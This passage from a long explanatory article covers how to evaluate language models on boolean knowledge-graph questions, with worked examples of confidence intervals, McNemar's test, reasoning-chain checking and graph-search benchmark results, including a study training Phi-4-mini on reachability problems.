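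Solving the formula for *a* gives *a* = (*s* − *e*)/(1 − 2*e*). Model A's score of 70% would correspond to a true accuracy of 75% if 10% of the labels were wrong, and 100% if 30% were wrong. A tester who doesn't know the error rate therefore can't tell whether 70% is a mediocre result or a perfect one.

The error rate has to come from checking the boolean labels themselves, which Zhang and colleagues' audit of LC-QuAD did not isolate.

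The formula also fails when errors favour one answer. Such errors can reverse the order of two models, whereas random errors shrink the gap between their scores. A fact missing from Wikidata can turn a simple "true" label into "false", but not the reverse. Suppose that 48 of the 240 "false" labels in the invented test are wrong for this reason. A model that gives the real answer to every question scores 90.4%, and all its apparent mistakes are on questions labelled false. A model that reads the incomplete graph perfectly but has no other knowledge of the world can score 100%.

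### How far one score can be trusted

Model A might have scored higher or lower on a different 500 questions of the same kind. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. Across many repeated tests, about 95% of intervals calculated this way would contain the model's true accuracy.

The textbook 95% interval is *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the score and *n* is the number of questions. For Model A, it runs from 66.0% to 74.0%. The formula works poorly on small tests. For example, if a model gets 20 out of 20 right, the interval has zero width. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated many tests with known true accuracies. With 100 questions, the intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time.

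They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is, with *z* = 1.96:

```
centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)
margin = z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) / (1 + z²/n)
```

The Python library SciPy calculates it in one line:

```
from scipy.stats import binomtest
binomtest(350, 500).proportion_ci(0.95, method="wilson")
```

For Model A, the Wilson interval is 65.8% to 73.9%, almost the same as before. For a score of 20 out of 20, it is 83.9% to 100%.

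Accuracy on a small group of questions needs its own interval. Model A's score of 95 out of 200 on questions without numbers has an interval of 40.7% to 54.4%, so the model may be slightly better than guessing or clearly worse. The same applies to recall, which is accuracy on true questions alone. In an example from *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026), a recall of 88% has a Wilson interval of 83.8% to 91.2% with 300 items, but 71.9% to 95.5% with 30.

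These intervals assume that the questions are independent. If several questions use the same subgraph, a model may get them all right or all wrong, and the real uncertainty is larger. The intervals also do not account for wrong labels.

### Comparing two models on the same questions

Model B takes the same test and gets 375 right (75%). Its Wilson interval, 71.0% to 78.6%, overlaps Model A's, which might suggest that the difference could be luck. But overlapping intervals are a poor test here, because both models answered the same questions. A table of their joint results is more informative:

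| | Model B right | Model B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A right | 320 | 30 | 350 |
| Model A wrong | 55 | 95 | 150 |
| Total | 375 | 125 | 500 |

On 415 questions, both models were right or both were wrong, so those questions don't help to show which model is better. McNemar's test, from 1947, uses only the other 85. If the models were equally good, each of the 85 would be as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. The actual split was 55 to 30. The test statistic is the squared difference divided by the sum:

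(55 − 30)² / (55 + 30) = 7.35

This corresponds to a *p*-value of about 0.007, the probability of a split at least this uneven if the models were equally good. An exact calculation with coin-toss probabilities gives about 0.009. The 95% interval for Model B's advantage is 1.4 to 8.6 percentage points.

If a tester treated the two scores as independent, the *p*-value would be about 0.08, so the difference would not be significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains that the same questions tend to be easy or hard for different models, so comparing models question by question removes some of the noise. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical case in which a model and its compressed version both score around 50% and differ on about 10% of questions. Treating their scores as independent would overstate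 the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.2.

Kübler and colleagues use a one-sided test because they only want to know whether compression made a model worse. Training on graph problems could raise or lower a KGQA score, so a two-sided test is safer.

Published differences between models can easily be too small to rule out chance. *DRBENCHER* (2026) tests whether models can identify an entity, look up its properties and calculate with them. On 268 questions, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 20.1% and Gemini Flash 18.4%, a difference with *p* = 0.243 on McNemar's test. Claude's lead over GPT-5.2, which scored 10.6%, had *p* < 0.001. Detecting a gain of one or two percentage points usually takes thousands of questions.

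A reader who has only the two totals can't run McNemar's test. Totals of 350 and 375 are compatible with anywhere from 25 to 275 disagreements, so the *p*-value could be far below 0.001 or as high as 0.13. Researchers should therefore publish the result for every question. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that calculates Wilson intervals and runs several paired tests on question-level results.

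### Checking the written steps against the triples

Blind guesses on true-or-false questions are right half the time. Under the same correction for guessing used for the no-graph baseline, 150 of Model A's 350 right answers could be lucky guesses, and the answers alone don't show which ones.

If the model writes out its reasoning, a tester can compare each step with the graph. Nguyen, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Evaluation of Chain-of-Thought in Multi-hop Reasoning with Knowledge Graphs*, automated this for questions over Freebase that needed at least two hops:

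1. The prompt asks for steps in a fixed format, so that each one can be matched to a triple.
2. A program finds the triple closest to each step. The match score is the average of three numbers: the similarity in meaning, and how closely the names of the subject and the object match words in the step.
3. If any step's score is below 0.7, the chain contains a factual error.
4. If a step doesn't start from the entity that the previous step reached, the chain is incoherent.
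5. If the chain passes both checks, the program compares the final answer with the correct one.

They tested six models from 2023, from 7-billion-parameter models up to ChatGPT. On average, the models scored 15.76 points lower for reasoning than for answers on the CWQ benchmark, and 16.44 points lower on GrailQA. ChatGPT scored 49.85 for answers and 37.13 for reasoning on CWQ, and 23.69 for answers and 4.17 for reasoning on GrailQA.

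The checking program's errors account for some of the gap. Two experts reviewed 100 of ChatGPT's responses on CWQ, and the program had accepted only 84% of the chains they considered sound. About 95% of the chains it accepted were sound. If those rates hold for the whole benchmark, ChatGPT's reasoning score on CWQ should be about 42, and the gap is closer to 8 points than 13. The same correction would hardly change the gap on GrailQA.

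Checking is easier if the prompt contains the subgraph, because the program only has to search a few hundred triples. On average, 85% of the triples that models cited under Canedo's strict prompt appeared in that prompt. When models had to list their evidence before answering, the share of genuine citations rose by 2.8 percentage points, but the F1 score of their answers fell by 0.021.

The marking program can wrongly fail correct answers here too. One of Canedo's formats, Cypher, represents entities with short codes, and models cited triples using those codes. The program didn't recognize the codes and rejected correct citations in 144 trials. Fixing this raised the format's citation score from 0.686 to 0.839.

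Benchmark questions can also be flawed. In *SAFE*, Kwon, Yoon and Hwang (2026) looked for a chain of supported facts behind each answer in three benchmarks that use text passages, and found none for 3% to 14% of the questions, depending on the dataset. When models checked their own steps as they went, average accuracy fell from 76.7% to 75.2%, while a separately trained checker raised it by 8.8 points. Passing a model's own check is therefore weak evidence that its reasoning is sound.

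### A true step can still be the wrong step

Suppose the graph records that Ada was born in Lyon, France, and works in Berlin, Germany. Asked "Was Ada born in Poland?", a model writes: "Ada works in Berlin. Berlin is in Germany. So the answer is false." Both steps match triples, they connect through Berlin, and the answer is right. But the model has used her workplace instead of her birthplace.

To catch this, the checker must compare the relations in the steps with those in the gold query. Nguyen and colleagues also measured how far each chain was from the correct path. But when the statement is false, the gold query matches nothing, so there is no correct path to compare. The tester has to specify the facts that contradict the statement, here Ada's birth in Lyon and Lyon's location in France. If the answer is "false" only because a fact is missing, no triple can support it, and the checker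 can only confirm that the fact is absent from the subgraph.

Some measures of grounding don't examine the steps. *Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and Wang, 2026) gives an answer 1 point if it comes entirely from a query on the graph, 0.5 if the model's own knowledge completes it, and 0 if it comes from the model alone. An answer from a query that used the wrong relation would still get the full point. Chain-of-thought prompting reached an F1 of 46.4 out of 100 on WebQSP, but its grounding score was zero by definition because the model had no access to the graph.

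Liu and colleagues then multiply the average grounding score by the average F1, so the result doesn't show whether the grounded answers were the correct ones. If half of the answers are fully grounded and half are correct, the product is 0.25 whether all of the grounded answers are correct or none are. Counting the answers that are both correct and grounded would avoid this problem.

Even a flawless chain of reasoning doesn't show how the model reached its answer. The model may have remembered or guessed the answer and then written steps that support it, which is easy when the relevant triples are in the prompt. A model may also reach an answer soundly but describe its steps badly.

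Changing the facts gives better evidence of whether the answer depends on the written steps. If the steps change correctly between the two halves of a label-swapped pair but the final answer stays the same, the answer probably didn't depend on them. A tester can also put an error into a half-finished chain and let the model continue. If the final answer changes to match the error, the written steps influenced it. If the answer stays the same, the result is ambiguous, because the model may not have used the steps or may have corrected the error using the triples.

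## How well current models find paths

Training on graph problems can help with KGQA by making models better at finding paths only if they have room to improve. Recent tests suggest that models find short paths reliably but often miss long ones. A model that can write and run a program can use it to do the search.

### Some history

In 2023, two benchmarks, NLGraph and GraphQA, put small graphs into prompts as text and asked models about paths, cycles and similar properties. *Actions Speak Louder than Prompts* (Finkelshtein, Cucerzan and colleagues, 2025) describes models' abilities in this early work as brittle and sensitive to input format. One theoretical explanation is that a transformer, the type of network behind language models, passes its input through a fixed number of layers before it produces each token, while longer paths need more search steps. Formally, a single pass belongs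 to the complexity class TC⁰, and most theorists believe that reachability lies outside it. Writing out intermediate steps removes this limit in principle, because the model can read back what it has written and continue from there.

Since then, AI companies have trained models to reason at length before answering, and scores have risen. In the Graphwalks test, the model runs a breadth-first search over a graph in the prompt and returns the nodes at a given depth. On prompts of under 128,000 tokens, OpenAI's o3 scored 77.3% in April 2025 and GPT-5.2 scored 94% that December, according to AI Stats, a site that collects benchmark results. Longer prompts are harder. LLM Stats' *Graphwalks BFS >128k* lists scores of 80.0% for Claude Mythos Preview, 61.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 45.4% for GPT-5.5.

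### A citation graph in 200,000 tokens

The most detailed recent evidence comes from *GraphNIAH* (Tran and Saparov, October 2026). It adapts the "needle in a haystack" test, in which a model has to find a small fact in a very long text. The needles are entries for real scientific papers, each with a title, authors and a reference list. The model has to work out which papers it can reach from a starting paper by following citations.

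They built each problem in four steps:

1. Sample a chain of 3*k* − 2 papers. The middle *k* papers form the path from the source to the target. The rest form two false trails of the same length, one leading away from the source and one from the target, so searching backwards offers no shortcut.
2. Add more papers with citation links to the chain until the group has between 100 and 250 papers. No addition closes a loop, so only one path joins any two papers.
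3. Build at least one more group of the same size, with no link to the first. If the answer to a yes-or-no question is "no", the target is in this other group.
4. Shuffle the entries into other material, such as Linux source code, books or further citation groups, until the prompt approaches 200,000 tokens.

The papers date from April 2026 or later, after the models' training data ends, so a model is unlikely to know the citations already. Although the text is real, the task tests plain reachability, because every link is a citation and the model may follow it in either direction.

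Each path contained *k* = 4, 8, 16 or 32 papers, making it 3, 7, 15 or 31 hops long. Some questions asked whether the source connects to a target, some asked which of four papers it connects to, and others asked how many papers it connects to in total. The eight models were two versions of GPT-5.6, three Gemini 3 models and three Qwen3.5 models.

### Models that fall back on "no"

On yes-or-no questions, most models found the short paths and missed the long ones. The table shows accuracy on questions whose correct answer was "yes":

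| Model | 3 hops | 7 hops | 15 hops | 31 hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | not run | 93% | 15% | 5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 88% | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 79% | 35% | 33% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 64% | 35% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 88% | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 88% | 21% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 76% | 14% | 0% | 10% |

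When the correct answer was "no", every model except Gemini 3.8 Flash scored at least 93% at every distance. The GPT-5.6 and Qwen models answered "no" to almost every question at 15 and 31 hops, so their overall accuracy at those distances was between 50% and 58%, about the same as guessing. Gemini 3.8 Flash answered "yes" too often at 31 hops, getting all 21 "yes" questions right but only 8 of the 22 "no" questions.

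There are only 14 to 21 "yes" questions at each distance, but some of the drops are too large to be chance. GPT-5.6 Sol got 13 out of 14 right at 7 hops and 3 out of 20 at 15 hops. The 95% Wilson intervals, 69% to 99% and 5% to 36%, do not overlap.

A model can justify a "no" only by searching the source's whole group, but it gets the same mark if it gives up early and answers "no". The counting questions help distinguish a full search from an abandoned one. In a separate experiment with 100 counting questions, GPT-5.6 Luna's typical answer was 30% of the true number of reachable papers, and Qwen3.5 35B's was 16%. Models that find so few have not searched enough to rule out a path.

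Luna and the three Qwen models never gave a correct count in these experiments. Gemini 3.8 Flash did best, but its accuracy fell from 79% to 25% as the group grew from 100 papers to 250. The other three models scored 5% or less on the largest groups. An exact count is a strict test, because one missed paper makes it wrong. If a model handled each paper correctly 99% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get 37% of counts right for groups of 100 and 8% for groups of 250.

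### Adding "none of these"

Models did much better when they had to choose one of four papers. At 31 hops, GPT-5.6 Sol chose correctly 69% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. In the yes-or-no questions at that distance, it had recognized only 1 of the 21 connected pairs.

Tran and Saparov suspected that the four-way choice was easier because one option was always right, so the model never had to conclude that no path exists. To test this, they added a fifth option to 100 of the questions, "None of these targets is reachable from the source," which was never the correct answer.

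| Model | Four options | With "none" added |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 68% | 14% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 72% | 15% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97% | 97% |

Luna chose the new option 85 times, so it named a paper at most 15 times, and 14 of those answers were right. Luna's and Qwen's responses were on average about half as long as before. Tran and Saparov conclude that these models stop searching earlier when a negative answer is available.

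Guessing by topic may explain part of the drop. Papers that cite one another tend to be about similar things, so a model can pick the most closely related of the four candidates by title without finding a path. Models were instructed in the prompt not to do this, but they may have done it anyway. When "none" is an option, a model that hasn't found a path no longer has to guess. The shorter responses support Tran and Saparov's explanation more, though both could contribute to the drop.

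On any boolean question over a knowledge graph, a model that stops searching early can still answer "false", and it will be right whenever the statement is false.

### Reasoning effort and newer models

Nearly all of these results come from models set to low reasoning effort. In the experiment that varied path length, GPT-5.6 Sol produced about 1,340 tokens per question, including its reasoning. That is hardly enough to write down the titles of 100 papers once, let alone keep a record of a search. But producing more tokens isn't sufficient, since the Qwen models produced about 15,000 per question and still missed most of the longer paths.

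Tran and Saparov tested three models at higher effort, using the same 100 questions of all types each time:

| Model | Low effort | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 39% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 71% | 75% | 66% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 40% | 39% | 40% |

Only Luna clearly improved with more effort. From low to high effort, it gained ten correct answers and lost none (McNemar's exact test, *p* ≈ 0.002), while writing eight times as many tokens. Gemini's drop from medium to high effort has a *p*-value of 0.02, but it is one of nine such comparisons, so it could easily be chance. GPT-5.6 Sol was not tested above low effort, and its failures on long paths may partly reflect that setting.

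Longer prompts made no statistically significant difference to accuracy. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 71% with 200,000 tokens and 60% with 922,000, while Luna went from 38% to 40%. With only 50 questions at the longer length, the test could have missed a moderate decline. The test also included no short prompts, so it does not show how the models would do with a few thousand tokens, which is closer to the size of a typical KGQA subgraph.

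Stronger models are now available, including GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and the Gemini 4 models. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* ranked Fable 5.2 first of 74 models for general ability. Tran and Saparov tested none of these models, so their results do not show the limit of what AI can do.

Better retrieval from long texts does not necessarily mean better search. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, it published scores for finding eight needles in a long text but none for searching a graph. On texts of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens, Astra scored 100.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol 91.5%. Sol was already good at finding individual passages, yet it missed almost all of the 31-hop paths in GraphNIAH. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI reported each model's best score at any effort level.

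### Letting a program do the search

A model that can run code does not have to carry out the search itself. It can write something like this:

```
from collections import deque

def distance(graph, start, target):
    queue = deque([(start, 0)])
    seen = {start}
    while queue:
        node, hops = queue.popleft()
        if node == target:
            return hops
        for neighbour in graph[node]:
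            if neighbour not in seen:
                seen.add(neighbour)
                queue.append((neighbour, hops + 1))
    return None
```

This is the same breadth-first search as the one worked by hand on Shirai and colleagues' five-node graph, and it returns `None` when no path exists. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Exploring Graph Learning Tasks with Pure LLMs* that a computer can solve problems of this kind exactly, without any learning.

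Finkelshtein and colleagues tested how much this helps. They generated 100 random graphs with 50 nodes each, picked 100 pairs of nodes in every graph, and asked for the length of the shortest path. The table gives the mean squared error, which is the average of the squared difference between the model's answer and the true length:

| How the model used the graph | 1 hop | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops | 5 or more |
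|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read everything within two hops in the prompt | 0 | 0 | 2.02 | 2.29 | 2.05 |
| Explored the graph with tools | 0 | 0 | 0.74 | 2.46 | 2.37 |
| Wrote and ran code | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The prompt for the first row left out the facts needed for paths longer than two hops, so that row is not a fair test of search beyond that distance. The tools are a better comparison because they let the model fetch the neighbours of any node. The model still had to keep track of the search itself, and it began to make mistakes at three hops. With code, it made no mistakes at any distance.

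Random graphs of this size rarely contain long paths, so most of the pairs in the last column were probably five or six hops apart. This matters little for the code, since a correct program is as reliable at 31 hops as at three. Errors are more likely to occur in turning text into data. In this experiment, the model received the graph as a table with each node's neighbours already listed. GraphNIAH's entries follow a fixed template, so a short program could probably extract the citations from them too.

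A model that can use code also doesn't need the whole graph in its prompt. For one network of Wikipedia pages in the same study, the text of a node's two-hop neighbourhood took 1,157,000 tokens on average, while a model that used code to fetch only what it needed used 57,100 tokens.

This gives people who only need answers from a graph a strong reason not to train a model to search unaided. In a test, though, letting the model write code changes what the score measures, much as letting it write SPARQL does.

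### What this means for questions over a knowledge graph

Failures at 31 hops are weak evidence about KGQA, where many questions take one or two. At 3 hops, the shortest distance in GraphNIAH, the seven models that Tran and Saparov tested got 88% to 100% of yes-or-no questions right, even though the relevant entries were scattered through a very long prompt. Finding a two-hop path among a few hundred triples should be easier. If one of these models does badly on such questions, poor search is probably not the main cause, and more practice at search would help little. Phi-4-mini, the small model that Shirai and colleagues trained to find paths, may have had more room to improve.

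Perfect search also does not guarantee good answers when meaning matters. Finkelshtein and colleagues had models sort scientific papers by subject, using the papers' titles and the citations between them. Writing code, the method that made no errors on shortest paths, had no consistent advantage over reading the two-hop neighbourhood in the prompt. On the Cora collection, code scored 85.2% and the prompt 83.4%. On PubMed, code scored 89.9% and the prompt 91.8%.

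The same applies to relations. The program above does not use them, so a model answering a question about Ada's birthplace would still have to specify which relations the program should follow.

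## Training on reachability and testing on LC-QuAD 2.0

A language model that reads the facts in its prompt has to choose the relations and do the search itself. Shirai and colleagues tested whether practising only the search improves its answers. They trained Phi-4-mini, a Microsoft model with about 4 billion parameters, on unlabelled graphs and then asked it boolean questions about Wikidata. It became very good at searching, but its best score on the Wikidata questions was 74.7%, compared with 70.7% without this training, and a difference that small could be due to chance.

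### Twelve thousand graph problems

The training set had four kinds of problem, with 3,000 of each. In two kinds, the model had to count either the nodes in a graph or the edges leading out of a given node (its degree). In the other two, it had to determine whether one node was reachable from another, using depth-first search for one kind and breadth-first search for the other. The graphs had 20 to 100 nodes and at most 500 edges. They came from seven random generators, whose output included stars, single chains and networks in which a few nodes have most of the edges. The answer to half of the reachability problems was "yes", so a model could not gain by always giving the same answer.

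A program wrote the reasoning steps for every problem. In one degree problem, the task is to count the nodes that "eulogy" leads to in a single step on the five-node graph searched by hand earlier. The steps are to look up the node number for "eulogy", which is 2, list the edges from node 2 to nodes 1 and 4, and give the count.

The main method was LoRA, which added rank-16 matrices to the model's attention layers, which relate each token to the others. The model usually did best on held-out problems after 10 to 15 passes through the data. Shirai and colleagues also tried P-Tuning and two versions of Graph Tokens, in which a separate network turns the graph into vectors for the language model to read. Graph Tokens alone collapsed on question answering, so they tested only LoRA and P-Tuning on PrOntoQA and Wikidata.

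### Larger graphs and new shapes

Before training, with three worked examples in the prompt, Phi-4-mini scored 38.2% on depth-first problems and 20.2% on breadth-first ones. Both scores are below 50%, so many of its responses probably contained no readable answer, and part of the improvement after training must come from learning the format. The scores on unfamiliar graphs show that the LoRA model also learned to search:

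| Test graphs | Depth-first | Breadth-first |
|---|---|---|
| Same kinds and sizes as in training | 98.2% | 99.6% |
| Searches that visit more nodes | 99.2% | 99.6% |
| Longer paths between the two nodes | 99.3% | 99.8% |
| Trees | 100% | 100% |
| Rings | 99.8% | 99.8% |

The graphs in the second and third rows had up to about 7,800 edges, more than 15 times the maximum in training.

The rings are the most convincing test. The graph was one large ring when the answer was "yes" and two smaller rings when it was "no". All the nodes look alike, so the only way to tell is to follow the ring, which takes half as many steps as the graph has nodes. Three quarters of the training searches had taken 19 steps or fewer. The LoRA model still scored 88% on 200-node graphs, which take 100 steps, but its accuracy fell towards chance on larger graphs.

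Writing out the search made this possible. A LoRA model trained to give only the answer scored 96% and 95% on graphs like those in training, but 48% on the rings. It may have relied on a shortcut. In the training data, searches for unreachable nodes tended to end quickly, so a start node with little around it was a clue that the answer was "no", but rings lack this clue.

### New graph tasks

Shirai and colleagues then gave the model four kinds of graph problem it had not been trained on. They also trained it further on 30 examples of each kind, and trained a fresh copy of Phi-4-mini on those examples alone. In the table, "graph training" means training on the original 12,000 problems.

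| New task | Untrained, three examples in the prompt | Graph training only | 30 examples only | Graph training, then 30 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does an edge lead from A to B? | 67.8% | 87.0% | 96.8% | 96.6% |
| List the shortest path | 28.8% | 19.2% | 54.4% | 72.0% |
| Count all the edges | 3.0% | 12.2% | 17.2% | 19.8% |
| Is there a cycle through this node? | 52.6% | 34.8% | 78.0% | 99.4% |

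Without examples of the new tasks, graph training lowered two of the four scores, including the one for cycles, where the model often failed to stop.

The last two columns are a fairer comparison because both models had been given the same examples. Graph training added 21 percentage points on cycles and 18 on shortest paths, the two tasks that require a search. It added almost nothing on the edge task, where both models scored close to 97%, or on the edge count, where there was plenty of room for improvement.

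### Puzzles about invented creatures

*Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (Saparov and He, 2022) introduced PrOntoQA, a set of logic puzzles written in ordinary sentences. In each puzzle, the model reads statements such as "Every cat is a carnivore" and must judge whether a further statement is true or false. The statements often use made-up words so that the model can't answer from memory. A program picks the true conclusion or its negation with equal probability, so guessing scores about 50%.

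In one puzzle, Max is a yumpus, and the question is whether Max is sour. As a graph, the relevant statements are:

```
max → yumpus → dumpus → wumpus → impus → tumpus → not sour
numpus → sour
```

The answer is "false". A search from Max reaches "not sour" after six hops and never reaches "sour". The statement about numpuses is a distractor. Without it, the only mention of sourness would be "not sour", and a model could guess the answer from that.

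Every arrow in this puzzle means that something belongs to a kind or has a property. The model therefore has no relations to choose between, and the puzzle is the same reachability problem as in training, but with new words. Search is also well suited to fixing the errors that Saparov and He found in GPT-3 and a successor, InstructGPT. Those models usually got single steps right, but when several valid steps were available, they sometimes took one that didn't help. Breadth-first search follows all of the valid steps, so it doesn't have to choose between them.

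Shirai and colleagues gave Phi-4-mini the puzzles in three forms:

| Form of the puzzle | Untrained | LoRA, after graph training |
|---|---|---|
| Original sentences | 47.2% | not reported |
| Graph converted by the researchers into the training format | 47.0% | 99.8% |
| Graph written by the untrained model | 54.6% | 77.4% |

Converting to the training format made no difference to the untrained model, so training caused the rise from 47.0% to 99.8%. Some of the rise may again come from learning to finish with a readable answer, but that could explain only a small part of a near-perfect score.

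The last row is closer to practical use, since nobody would convert every question by hand. The score of 77.4% is still much better than the untrained model's, though 22 points below the score with the researchers' graphs. The untrained model may have left out or misread some statements, and its graphs also used names where the training graphs used numbers. Without a score for the original sentences, we also can't tell whether the trained model would recognize a reachability problem that hadn't been turned into a graph.

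### The LuAZ-967 in two formats

Wikidata's facts have relation names, but the training format cannot represent them. Shirai and colleagues therefore tested two ways of writing each subgraph. One was a plain list of triples, such as (LuAZ-967, wheelbase, 1800) for the Soviet amphibious vehicle described earlier. The other converted the subgraph into numbered nodes and unlabelled edges, as in training.

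To get rid of the labels, the conversion fuses each relation with its object into a single node. This is a shortened version of the converted LuAZ-967 graph, with all of its edges but only some of its nodes:

```
0:  LuAZ-967
1:  amphibious vehicle
2:  Soviet Union
3:  wheelbase | 1800
7:  subclass of | amphibious vehicle
9:  country of origin | Soviet Union
12: subclass of | watercraft

0 → 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10
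1 → 11, 12, 13
2 → 14
```

"Amphibious vehicle" now appears twice, once as node 1 and once inside node 7. The original triples contain a two-hop path from the LuAZ-967 through "amphibious vehicle" to "watercraft". In the converted graph, the first hop ends at node 7, which has no outgoing edges, while the edge to "watercraft" starts at node 1. The Soviet Union is split between nodes 2 and 9 in the same way.

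All 12 triples are still there, but they now form three separate stars, with no path longer than one hop. The conversion rule imposes this limit on any graph it produces, because a fused node such as "subclass of | amphibious vehicle" is never the subject of a triple and so never gets an outgoing edge.

Suppose the question were "Is the LuAZ-967 a kind of watercraft?" A model that searched the converted graph exactly as in its training would find no path and answer "false". To answer correctly, it would have to treat nodes 1 and 7 as connected because they contain the same name, which the training never required.

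The actual question is whether the wheelbase equals 1800, and the break in the path doesn't affect the answer. The model has to find the LuAZ-967's node number, match "wheelbase equal to 1800" to node 3, and check that an edge leads from 0 to 3. Many of LC-QuAD 2.0's boolean questions probably need only this kind of lookup, and for those the converted test involves hardly any search.

The two prompts also differ in their instructions. Both include an instruction to do a breadth-first search, but the converted prompt adds that the answer depends on whether a path in the graph supports the question. It also has the question before the graph as well as after it. Any of these changes could cause a difference in results between the formats.

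Other research suggests that format could matter a lot here. *Lost in Serialization* (Herbst, Karbevska and colleagues, 2025) used four text styles to present the same graphs to G1, a pair of Qwen models that other researchers had trained on graph problems. The larger G1 model's accuracy typically varied by 10.5 percentage points between styles, compared with 5.9 for the Qwen model it came from. However, one style based on programming code caused most of G1's variation. On average, G1 did best in the style it had trained on.

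In Canedo's study of larger models, format mattered mainly on one-hop questions, and the spread between formats was 2.6 times as wide for mid-tier models as for the strongest ones. Format therefore deserves particular attention when a small model answers one-hop questions.

### The Wikidata scores

Shirai and colleagues tested the models on 475 boolean questions, of which 156 did not involve numbers. They set aside 30 questions as training examples and wrote the reasoning steps for those by hand. These 30 seem to be separate from the 475, because removing them would leave 445 questions, and no whole number of correct answers out of 445 gives a score of 74.7%.

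The paper reports accuracy for all the questions and for the non-numeric ones, so the scores for the 319 numeric questions can be found by subtraction. For example, the untrained model answered 336 questions correctly overall (70.7%) and 81 of the non-numeric ones (51.9%), which leaves 255 of the 319 numeric questions, or 79.9%.

| Training | Format | All 475 | 156 non-numeric | 319 numeric (calculated) |
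|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority baseline | | 52.2% | 61.6% | 52.4% or 58.9% |
| None | Triples | 70.7% | 51.9% | 79.9% |
| None | Converted | 50.7% | 26.3% | 62.7% |
| Graph training | Triples | 62.5% | 46.2% | 70.5% |
| Graph training | Converted | 62.1% | 64.1% | 61.1% |
| 30 examples | Converted | 70.3% | 47.4% | 81.5% |
| Graph training, then 30 examples | Converted | 74.7% | 66.0% | 79.0% |

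The numeric baseline has two possible values because the paper does not specify whether "true" or "false" was the more common answer in each group. If the same answer was more common overall and among the non-numeric questions, the baseline is 52.4%. Otherwise, it is 58.9%.

The best model answered 355 questions correctly, 19 more than the untrained model did with plain triples. If we treat the two scores as independent, the difference is about 1.4 times its standard error (the typical size of chance variation in such a difference), which gives a *p*-value of about 0.17. Based on the published totals, the two models could have disagreed on anywhere from 25 to 259 questions, so McNemar's test could give a *p*-value below 0.001 or as high as 0.24.

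All of the gain came from the non-numeric questions. The best model got 22 more of these right than the untrained model and three fewer of the numeric ones. But the untrained model was easy to beat on non-numeric questions, because it had scored below the majority baseline, which always gives the most common answer. The best model's 66.0% is only seven questions, or about 1.2 standard errors, above that baseline.

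### Three comparisons that change only the graph training

The comparison of 74.7% with 70.7% mixes three changes, because the better model had graph training, 30 examples and a different text format. Other pairs of rows differ only in graph training. The next table shows how many right answers it added or removed in each case:

| What both models had | Non-numeric | Numeric | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
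| Triples, no examples | −9 | −30 | −39 |
| Converted format, no examples | +59 | −5 | +54 |
| Converted format, 30 examples | +29 | −8 | +21 |

Graph training made the model worse when the format was plain triples, which someone with a list of Wikidata facts would be most likely to use. The loss of 39 correct answers is about 2.7 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

Much of the gain of 54 in the second row comes from the untrained model's low score of 26.3% on non-numeric questions. A model that always gave the rarer answer would have scored 38.4%, so giving the same answer every time can't explain a score that low. As with P-Tuning's 29.1%, many of the responses probably had no usable answer, and some of the gain would then come just from learning to give one.

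The third row is the best evidence for transfer. Both models had been trained on the same 30 Wikidata questions in the same format, so neither had to infer the format from the prompt alone. On non-numeric questions, the model with graph training scored 66.0% and the other 47.4%, a difference of about 3.4 standard errors. Over all 475 questions, the difference shrinks to 1.5 standard errors because graph training did not help on numeric questions.

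One-sided answers could still explain much of the non-numeric gap. A model that doesn't use the facts can score from 38.4% to 61.6% on these questions, depending on how often it gives the more common answer. The 47.4% score is inside that range, and the 66.0% score is just above it. If one model tended to answer "true" and the other "false", there would be a large gap even if both were poor at using the graph. Separate scores for true and false questions would show whether this happened, but the published results don't include them.

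The 30 examples had a larger effect than the 12,000 graph problems. In the converted format, the examples raised the untrained model's right answers from 241 to 334, a gain of 93, compared with a gain of 54 from graph training. For the graph-trained model, the examples added 57 right answers on numeric questions and only three on the others.

In the same comparison, graph training lowered P-Tuning's score from 60.2% with 30 examples alone to 52.8%. P-Tuning answered four more non-numeric questions correctly after graph training and 39 fewer numeric ones. It was the weaker method throughout, so this doesn't cancel the LoRA result, but the benefit of graph training clearly depends on how the model is trained.

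### The researchers' explanations

Shirai and colleagues acknowledge that their models struggled with the Wikidata questions, and they offer three reasons.

They first point out that the Wikidata graphs differed in size from the training graphs and, when written as triples, included relation names. Size is probably not the main problem, because the LoRA model did well on graphs much larger than those in training, and the converted LuAZ-967 graph has just 15 nodes. Relation names are a more likely cause, since plain triples were the format in which graph training lowered the score.

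Their next explanation is that following paths and counting nodes is often not enough. Their examples are the question about Pope Paul VI's work in two cities and "Is the luminosity of the Alpha Andromedae less than 240?", which requires a comparison. However, the untrained Phi-4-mini did far better on numeric questions than on the rest, so it could already compare numbers.

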